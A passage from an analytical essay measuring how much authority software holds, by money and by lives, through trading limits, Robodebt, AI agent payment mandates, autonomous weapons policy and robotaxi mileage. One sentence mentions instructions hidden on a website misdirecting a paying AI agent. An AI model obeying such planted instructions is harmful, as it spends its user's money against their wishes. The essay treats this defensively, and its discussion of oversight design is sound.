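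RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, covers all three quantities in the bound. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must limit the value of orders and the positions the algorithm may build. These limits give *L*. The firm must also limit the number of orders, securities and trading venues, which can restrain the rate *r*, depending on how it sets those limits. Every firm must have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue, which shortens *T*. It must also be able to tell which algorithm sent each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, describes this as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

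A kill function can't reverse a completed trade. Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, so stopping the system one minute after the opening would still have left the firm with about 90,000 trades. A kill function also helps only if somebody decides to use it, and Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. A preset limit takes effect without anyone diagnosing the problem, which seems to me the best argument for relying on it first.

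Circuit breakers limit the market as a whole. The market-wide breakers in force during the May 2010 crash didn't halt trading, and in 2012 the SEC approved tighter ones. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent does so again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the day. In May 2010 the SEC was also already working with the exchanges on a pause for any single stock whose price moved too far. A companion mechanism to the 2012 breakers blocks trades in a stock outside a band around its recent average price, and pauses the stock for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

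These breakers respond to price moves regardless of who or what caused them, so they address some of the harm to others that the exposure bound omits, but they don't limit any single program. A faulty router could spread its purchases over hundreds of stocks, move each by 3 percent, and ruin its owner without triggering a pause. Pauses can also shift trouble to markets that remain open. Trading pauses at the CME may have amplified the pound's abrupt fall in October 2016, according to Bank of England analysis reported in The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*.

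### How much trading algorithms do

People often cite the share of trading done by algorithms to show how much authority software has in finance. Official estimates are irregular and measure different things. In 2014, ESMA estimated that high-frequency trading made up 24 percent of the value of EU share trading when it counted firms whose main business this was, and 43 percent when it used how quickly firms changed or cancelled their orders. CFTC economists found that well over half the volume in the main US financial futures contracts between 2012 and 2014 had an automated system on at least one side. A 2020 report from the Bank for International Settlements put execution algorithms at 10 to 20 percent of spot currency trading, meaning trades for immediate delivery. These figures are too old to describe the markets of 2026, and they can't be added together or ranked.

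Newer volume figures would still not measure how much money software could lose, because volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. Suppose one program trades $1 billion a day by repeatedly buying and selling $10,000 of shares, and other software shuts it down once it has lost $50,000. A second program makes one $500 million purchase a month. The first accounts for about 98 percent of their combined monthly volume, assuming 21 trading days, but the second could lose the full $500 million, which is 10,000 times the first program's limit.

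Volume also includes trades that software didn't decide to make. When a pension fund's manager orders a sale and an execution algorithm places the orders, the whole sale counts as algorithmic trading, although the manager made the main decision. A program's usual share of trading is also a poor predictor of its share on a day when it fails. SMARS usually handled about 1 percent of trading in US-listed shares, but on the morning it failed, Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks.

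## Measuring by money: business and government decisions

A faulty trading program can ruin its owner in an hour because it repeats its mistake many times a second. Software that pays insurance claims, approves loans or collects debts works far more slowly, and each decision usually involves a small sum. The exposure bound still applies, but the rate *r* is low and the time to stop, *T*, can be months or years.

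### Claims that no employee handles

In straight-through processing, software processes a claim, loan application, payment or invoice from start to finish without an employee. *Bearbeitung von Reklamationen*, a guide from the software vendor Infrrd, explains how this works in insurance. Business rules sort the claims by value, severity, coverage, risk and whether the documents are complete. If a claim passes every rule, the software can set the settlement amount and send the claim to payment. If a claim fails a rule, the software puts it in a queue for an adjuster or another specialist, along with the reasons it failed.

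Software that makes payments can be measured by the amount it pays out without human involvement, and by that amount as a share of everything the firm pays. If an insurer pays $10 million in claims a month and its software settles $1 million of that on its own, the share is 10 percent. A claim that a clerk approves is not included in the software's total, even if the approval takes only seconds.

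The untouched value helps to estimate the exposure, but the two are not the same. If the insurer audits its automatic payments every three months, a fault that made all of them wrong could cost $3 million before anyone noticed. A fault that also let through more claims than usual could cost more.

Alan Schnitzer, chief executive of the large US insurer Travelers, told analysts in January 2026 that more than half of the company's claims are eligible for straight-through processing and that customers use it for about two-thirds of those (Carrier Management, 2026). Software therefore settles roughly a third of the company's claims, or about 500,000 of the 1.5 million it handled in 2025.

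Travelers paid more than $23 billion on those 1.5 million claims, about $15,000 each, but Schnitzer's percentages are shares of claims, not of dollars. If the straight-through claims averaged $2,000, software paid out $1 billion without human handling, or 4 percent of the total. If they averaged as much as the other claims, it paid out nearly $8 billion. The lower figure is probably closer, since an insurer has good reason to start with small, simple claims. The percentages also come from an executive's statements to investors, and Travelers itself decides which claims count as straight-through.

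Other insurers publish how fast they pay claims, but speed doesn't measure how much authority software has, because a firm could pay just as fast by hiring more clerks. For example, MSIG Singapore has a rules-based system that can process eligible travel claims automatically, and it settled 92 percent of its fast-track claims within three days, according to Insurance Business' *Singapore insurer automates travel claims payouts*.

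For a loan, the untouched value is the amount lent. A lender may learn that its software approved the wrong people only months later, when borrowers stop paying, and by then it may have approved thousands more under the same rule. The time it takes to stop the software therefore depends partly on how long those borrowers take to stop paying.

Card payments show how the share can mislead. Software at the cardholder's bank approves or declines each payment within seconds, and nearly all of the money moves without an employee looking at the payment. Visa's payments volume recently passed $4 trillion for the first time, according to Forkast. But the cardholder has already chosen the goods, the shop and the price. The bank's software can refuse a payment or let a fraudulent one through, which is much less authority than deciding how to spend $4 trillion.

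Another weakness is that the untouched value counts only money the software pays out. In Infrrd's sequence, software can approve a claim alone, but doubtful claims go to a person. Mistaken approvals cost the insurer money, so it has good reason to look for them. If the software could also refuse claims alone, its refusals would add nothing to the untouched value, even though a wrong refusal can hurt the customer badly. For example, the program in the first section that turned down the hospital patient's claim would score zero for that decision.

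### Content moderation in the European Union

Online platforms' removals of posts and product listings are among the most numerous decisions of this kind. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send the affected user a "statement of reasons" for each restriction. A public database has collected these statements since 25 September 2023 (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*).

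On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements explaining content moderation decisions from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 active platforms. The platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated, or about 1.6 billion decisions at a rate of 105 per second. The most common ground was a breach of the platform's own terms that fitted none of the listed categories.

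Most of the billions of decisions seem to concern shopping rather than political arguments. According to Maynard's *DSA statements of reasons*, a personal analysis of the database, Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority of all statements, almost entirely for product listings that fall outside what the marketplace accepts. The 60 largest platforms file about 99.97 percent of the total.

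The 43 percent therefore depends heavily on how one company labels its decisions. If Google Shopping filed more than half of the statements in those six months, it can't have marked all of them as fully automated, because the overall share would then exceed 50 percent. A change in how Google Shopping labels its decisions could move the EU-wide figure by tens of percentage points even if no platform changed how it moderates content.

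The platforms report on themselves, and each has to judge whether a decision was fully automated. One company might count a removal as partly human because an employee wrote the rule, while another might require an employee to have seen the post. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how the statements reach the database automatically. The Commission has since aligned the database's content categories with those in the platforms' periodic transparency reports, so that researchers can look for mismatches, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity content moderation practices*. Such comparisons can expose careless reporting but can't show that a label is true, because the same company supplies both figures.

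The count also leaves out the large class of decisions in which software examines a post and leaves it up, because platforms file statements only for restrictions. The 43 percent is therefore a share of restrictions, not of all decisions by moderation software. It also ignores what each restriction cost, so delisting a duplicate phone case counts the same as delisting a small business's only product.

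### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software that did simple arithmetic to demand money from people on welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent public inquiry, found that the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for their yearly income. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*.

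A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims a benefit only in the 13 fortnights without work, and correctly reports an income of zero for each. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the scheme estimates that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$300. The system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$350 a fortnight, and raises a debt of 13 × A$350 = A$4,550, although she owes nothing.

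In this example the tax office's figure, the student's reports and the division are all correct. The mistake is assuming that a year's income arrives in equal parts. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by the expert who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, says this is unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. *Max Autonomy* warned about this kind of mismatch between two systems. The tax office needed only the yearly total, but a person's benefit depended on when they earned the money.

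Such errors mostly went in one direction, because people tend to claim benefits when they earn least, and averaging overstates their income in those fortnights. It understates their income in the fortnights when they earn more, but they are less likely to be claiming then. A test on people with steady wages would have found nothing wrong, because averaging gives the right answer for them.

The scheme changed over time. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the tax that employers withhold from wages), followed by an "Online Compliance Intervention" and two later versions. In earlier compliance work, an officer investigated a mismatch before the department claimed a debt, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The online system dropped that check and left recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes for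 jobs they had left years before. Recipients were then the only people likely to notice an error, and they had no power to stop the process.

| | Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Period | July 2015 to November 2019 |
| People who received debt notices | 526,000 |
| People with unlawful debts | More than 400,000 |
| Unlawful debts | A$1.73 billion |
| Average per person | Up to about A$4,300 |
| Average per month | About A$33 million |

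The number of notices comes from Information Age, and Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives the dates, the sum and the number of people with unlawful debts. The averages are calculated from those figures. The two counts of people differ, perhaps because some notices were based on evidence other than income averaging.

Knight Capital lost about A$33 million every few minutes. Robodebt did damage much more slowly, but it did more in total because it ran for over four years. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, but the government continued it until November 2019. During those years, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission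 report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the system kept producing others.

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The method was also unlawful, so the department had given software an authority the department itself didn't have. Limiting the size of each debt wouldn't have helped much, since individual debts were modest. If the system could have raised only a set number of debts before officers checked a sample against real payslips, the check would probably have exposed the problem within weeks.

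The A$1.73 billion also doesn't measure all of the harm. People took out loans, used credit cards and drew on their retirement savings to repay debts they didn't owe. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A debt program that wrongly demands $50 has the same exposure in dollars as a refund program that wrongly pays $50, but the debt program can take money that someone needs for food.

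### How AI agents get permission to pay

Payment processors are now writing rules for AI agents that spend money. These rules resemble those for trading programs more than those for Robodebt, because they start with a limit on what the software may spend.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard from Google, uses digitally signed permissions called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy specific goods, and a payment mandate proves to the card's provider and the payment companies that it may pay for them. In "direct" mode, the user reviews and approves the final purchase. In "autonomous" mode, the user approves constraints in advance, and the agent later chooses a purchase and signs for it with its own digital key.

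AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints available for payments. Most of them correspond to a part of the exposure bound:

| Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|
| Amount range | Limits a single payment |
| Budget | Limits total spending (*L*) |
| Recurrence | Limits how often the agent may pay (*r*) |
| Execution dates | Limit when it may pay (*T*) |
| Allowed payees | Limits who can receive the money |

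In the specification's example, the agent may spend up to $200 at one demonstration shop, and the permission expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds after getting permission, the agent signs for a $199 purchase.

If an agent may use a mandate repeatedly, it can spend much more than the limit on a single payment. An agent that may spend $200 once a month, 12 times, can spend a total of $2,400. An overall budget of $1,000 would cap the total at that amount. If the user instead allowed payments on demand, with no budget and no maximum number, an agent that made five $200 purchases a minute could spend $60,000 in an hour.

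AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary, predictable code must check the mandates, even if a language model runs other parts of the process. The card's provider must make this check before it releases the payment details. Knight's $2 million limit was not tied to a check of this kind. Even under AP2, a budget works only if whoever checks it keeps an accurate running total of earlier payments.

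Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) also requires every mandate to include an expiry time and a monetary limit, called a "decline threshold". One of its sample instructions asks an agent to buy a list of school supplies for under $100. But the customer keeps most of the authority. In the guide's standard workflow, the agent only displays the options, and the customer picks the product and the card. Visa says the customer must normally also have set up a passkey, a login tied to their device, before an agent can create a purchase instruction.

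Mastercard's version, developed with Google, is called Verifiable Intent. It creates a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, and in more autonomous purchases the merchant can assess whether to ask for further confirmation (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The project's public documentation, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, gives examples of its two modes. The instruction "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" leaves the agent nothing to decide, while "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse" lets it choose the goods.

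A cap blocks any payment above the limit, while an approval threshold sends it to a person, as the refund program did with requests above $50. Neither checks whether a purchase within the limit is sensible. An agent that spends $299 on a child's racket for an adult has obeyed its mandate. If instructions that someone has hidden on a website misdirect the agent, the cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

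A buyer can sometimes recover the money. PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* reports that, under Mastercard's scheme, unauthorised transactions are covered by existing chargeback procedures, in which a bank reverses a disputed card payment. But those procedures are built for one clear order placed at human speed. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* warns that there is no settled way to undo a payment that has passed through a chain of agents paying other agents.

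### How much agents spend

The best public figures cover payments on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Visa's article reports on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things such as data or computing time as it requests them. The protocol processed about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions from its launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026. These figures exclude test payments and wash trades (payments made to inflate the volume) identified by analysts at the data firm Artemis. A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

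Even these figures may be unreliable. Visa's article puts the average payment on both protocols at "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals imply about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for the newer protocol. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, which also uses Artemis data, gives a peak of 4.85 million x402 transactions a month. Twelve months at that peak would total 58 million, barely half the number in Visa's article. The two counts must use different definitions, so the dollar totals are probably more reliable.

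Those dollar totals have not grown steadily. CryptoSlate reports that monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. It also reports that many digital wallets still require a person to approve each payment, and the time this takes can be worth more than the payment.

There seems to be no reliable public total for spending by agents that pay with ordinary cards. Much of the activity is still experimental. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that Santander and Mastercard completed, in a controlled environment, what they described as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent. In March 2026 Forrester reported that OpenAI was shutting down Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, and sending customers to merchants' own checkouts instead.

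AI agents probably have authority to spend far less money than the software that pays insurance claims. If Travelers' 500,000 straight-through claims averaged only $100 each, they would come to $50 million a year, more than three times x402's total for nearly a year across all its users. But as with trading, the amount normally spent is a poor guide to how much could be lost. An agent that normally makes 14-cent payments could lose $10,000 if its wallet holds that much and it has no budget.

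## Measuring by lives: weapons

A small attack drone has almost no authority when measured by money. If a $500 drone hits the wrong target, its owner loses $500. That figure leaves out anyone the drone kills, much as the A$1.73 billion left out most of what Robodebt did to people.

The usual argument for a separate measure is moral. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) objects that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. There are also practical reasons. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment and a tribunal can cancel a debt, but nobody can undo a death. Measuring lives and money on the same scale would also require putting a price on a life. If that price were based on earnings, a weapon used near poor people would look safer than the same weapon used near rich people.

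The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Autonomy in movement or navigation doesn't matter under this definition, so a drone that can fly itself home has no more authority over life than one that a pilot steers all the way.

The moral argument against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on how many people a weapon can kill. If it is wrong for software to decide that a person dies, a drone that can kill one person is already unacceptable. The ICRC (2026) accepts this argument for some weapons and wants a treaty to ban any that target people directly, along with any whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It asks for limits on all other autonomous weapons, and setting those limits requires something to count.

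### What can be counted

The ICRC proposes limits on the types of target a weapon may attack, on the duration, area and scale of its operation, and on the situations in which armies use it. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. A few facts about each activation cover most of this: how many people are within the weapon's reach, how large an area it searches and for how long, what class of object it may attack, and whether a person chose the specific target.

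Suppose a munition flies at 100 km/h for two hours and its camera covers a strip 1 km wide, so it can search 200 square kilometres. If 50 people live in each square kilometre, 10,000 people are within its reach, and the software may find its target among any of them. But the munition has one warhead, which might kill five people at most, so its exposure in lives is five.

The size of the search also affects the chance of a mistake. Suppose the munition is searching for missile launchers, there are none in the area, and the software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it passes 400 lorries, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 percent. If its operators cut the search to one hour and 200 lorries, the chance falls to about 18 percent, with the same software and exposure of five lives. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all the lorries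 are the same model, the software may mistake every one of them or none.

These figures describe a particular activation of a weapon more than the weapon itself. The same munition has almost nobody within reach over open desert and perhaps a million people over a city, so a manufacturer can't give a single figure for it.

### Ship and missile defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many navies use as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects that meet its criteria. The crew are formally on the loop because they can switch it off, but they have little time to intervene usefully. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second takes less than seven.

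By the other counts, Phalanx has modest authority. It defends a few kilometres around its ship and targets fast incoming objects. Few bystanders are at sea, but people can still be in the line of fire. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. According to a later Pentagon account, the gun fired at the chaff and four rounds hit the Missouri, injuring nobody.

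The Patriot missile system defends a much larger volume of air, which friendly aircraft also use. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery interrogated the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing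 both men in the Tornado.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which later advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In this war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because there were so few real missiles, Patriot wrongly destroyed two friendly aircraft for the nine missiles it engaged, even though its error rate was only about one in 20,000 flights, which would be impressive in most software.

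A person made the final decision to fire the Patriot missile that killed the Tornado's crew. But the Patriot crew got nearly everything they knew about the aircraft from the software that had misclassified it, much as the trader's picture of the market came entirely from a program.

### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2

A loitering munition flies over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. Some give software very little authority, because an operator watches the video and picks the target. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, gives software much more. It searches for the kinds of radar transmissions it has been programmed to recognise and attacks the source. Its operators therefore choose an area and a class of target, and the munition finds the particular radar. That class is narrow and the targets are usually military, but the soldiers who operate a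 radar are often beside it.

The most famous case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there, wrote that a year earlier drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The British campaign group Article 36 quotes the panel's next sentence in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The weapons, the panel wrote, "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

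The panel's passage describes what the weapons were programmed to do. It doesn't identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or report that anyone died in one, so it doesn't establish what many news outlets reported, that a machine had for the first time decided by itself to kill someone. The word "remotely" suggests that an operator was involved in at least some of the attacks. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised an autonomous mode, but its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. That is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't settle what happened in Libya either.

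A confirmed first case may never appear, because the wreckage looks the same whether a person or software selected the target. The best evidence would be the drone's log or its operator's testimony, and the side that has these gains little by publishing them. Activists at the 2026 UN talks said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Which attack came first also depends on what counts as autonomous. If a munition that picks out radars qualifies, the first autonomous attack probably took place well before the Kargu-2 became known.

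### Drones that guide themselves at the end

Operators steer many Ukrainian attack drones by live video. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. With last-stage guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the remaining distance.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Manufacturers advertise similar gains for their guidance modules. These are wartime estimates and sales claims, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

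Such a drone has less authority than the much older Harpy, even though its software may be better at recognising objects, because a person chooses the specific target and the software controls only the last part of the flight. During those final seconds, nobody can call off the attack if a child walks up to the vehicle, and the software may start tracking a different vehicle nearby. With a small change to the code, a manufacturer could also use much the same image recognition to let the drone look for a target by itself, which would give the software much more authority.

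| | Area | Duration | Class of target | Did a person choose the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | A few kilometres around the ship | As long as the crew leaves it on | Incoming missiles and aircraft | No, but the crew can stop it |
| Patriot, Tornado case | A large volume of shared airspace | As long as the battery is on watch | Missiles and aircraft | The crew approved the software's choice |
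| Harpy | Wherever its operators send it | Hours | Radars | No |
| Drone with last-stage guidance | The end of one flight path | Seconds | Whatever the operator marks | Yes |

### What the Pentagon requires

US policy on these weapons is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. As the Arms Control Association has pointed out, the directive doesn't explain what "appropriate" means.

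The directive is much more precise about who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a given model. A drone that guides itself in the last stage of its flight is therefore still semi-autonomous if an operator picked its target. A munition that may attack any radar of a given type is autonomous.

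An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military fields it. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input. The directive uses two of the ICRC's limits, time and area, but lets each programme set the numbers.

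Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Phalanx fits the second exemption, and so does Patriot when it protects a base. That exemption makes sense by most of the counts, since these weapons have a narrow task and a crew to watch them. But it also covers the type of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. A Patriot aimed at a supposed missile is targeting equipment, even if the target is actually a crewed Tornado jet.

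The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has passed laws on notification of these waivers, most recently in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA). It is unclear how often the review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic says the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

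The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

### How much target selection software does

The Pentagon says publicly that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that the military approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", but it also describes possible future systems in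 which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. That change would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine isn't evidence that any such systems are in use, but it undercuts the idea that the present arrangement is a settled principle.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published one of the few outside reviews of such projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), it surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and a weapon that nobody monitors has no supervisor on the loop. Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole Pentagon, and some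 were at an early stage.

The Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one Autonomous Warfare Command, with initial operations due by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A larger drone fleet does not necessarily give software more decision authority, since each attack could still have a human operator.

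*Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Such software may matter more than drones, because a drone with one warhead has an exposure of a few lives, while a program that draws up target lists for a whole campaign could affect thousands. Every weapon that acts on those lists still formally counts as semi-autonomous, because an officer approved each target. How much of a check that approval provides depends on the review, and some Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target.

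### The military reply

Armed forces have a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot. A ship's crew can't assess a dozen missiles arriving within seconds, so requiring them to try would mainly get sailors killed. The revised US doctrine applies this argument more broadly, warning that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

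That is a much bigger claim, because the speed of an incoming missile explains why software should shoot at it, but not why software should choose which parked lorry to attack. The lorry will usually still be there in a minute. An army may reply that it will lose if the enemy attacks parked lorries faster, but the enemy can make the same argument, so each side's speed gives the other a reason to remove people from the decision.

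Jamming is a reason for a different kind of delegation, in which software guides a drone through the last stage of an attack. Without such guidance, an army that insists on continuous human control must abandon the attack if the link fails. The software gains little extra authority, because a person has already chosen the target. Jamming is a weaker reason to let a drone that has lost its link find a new target, although an army that has already paid for the drone will be tempted to allow it.

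The United States has also argued that automation can spare civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, it cited munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that could show commanders more clearly where civilians are, and more accurate strikes. Machines also don't shoot out of fear or anger. Particular automated weapons could well spare civilians, and if they do, a ban based only on the moral argument would lead to more deaths. But nobody has published the comparison needed to settle this, which is civilian deaths per attack with and without human target selection, in similar places and against similar enemies. A more accurate weapon may also lead commanders to approve attacks they would otherwise have refused.

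### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They have made some progress on the definition. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report and a set of elements for a possible agreement by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript (2026). By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from that text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty.

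The treaty's review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations, and about 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026). Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want jam-resistant drones, was among the countries that backed a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

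After a night of talks, the conference agreed to a compromise on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but the convention works by consensus, so any one party can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

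## Measuring by lives: cars, aircraft and medical devices

A weapon kills people when it works as intended. A driverless taxi, an airliner or an insulin pump kills them only when something goes wrong, so the worst that one of them could do isn't very informative. Any car can kill a pedestrian, whoever drives it. Safety engineers instead estimate how many deaths to expect from a system over a year, or over the life of a fleet:

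expected deaths = amount of use × fatality rate

The amount of use is a count of what the system does, such as miles for cars, flights for airliners or years of wear for insulin pumps. The fatality rate is the average number of deaths per unit of use. For US roads in 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator, estimates 36,640 deaths at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. Americans must therefore have driven about 3.3 trillion miles. (Traffic researchers call the amount of use "exposure", which has nothing to do with the worst-case exposure of a trading program.)

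Suppose a taxi company's software drives 100 million miles in its first year, at 2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the expected number of deaths is 2. A few years later, better software drives 300 million miles a year at 0.5 deaths per 100 million. Expected deaths fall to 1.5 a year, even though the software has more authority, making three times as many of the decisions on which lives depend. Human drivers covering the same 300 million miles at the 2025 rate would have killed about 3.3 people, so the expansion also saved lives.

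A health minister would rightly care more about deaths than about authority, but the amount of use still matters because the fatality rate can change overnight. If a bad update made the software ten times as dangerous, the larger fleet would cause 15 deaths a year, compared with 5 for a fleet with the same software and a third of the mileage.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage for this calculation. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, though they can request advice from remote staff. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. The national total is higher, since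 Waymo also operates in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and elsewhere.

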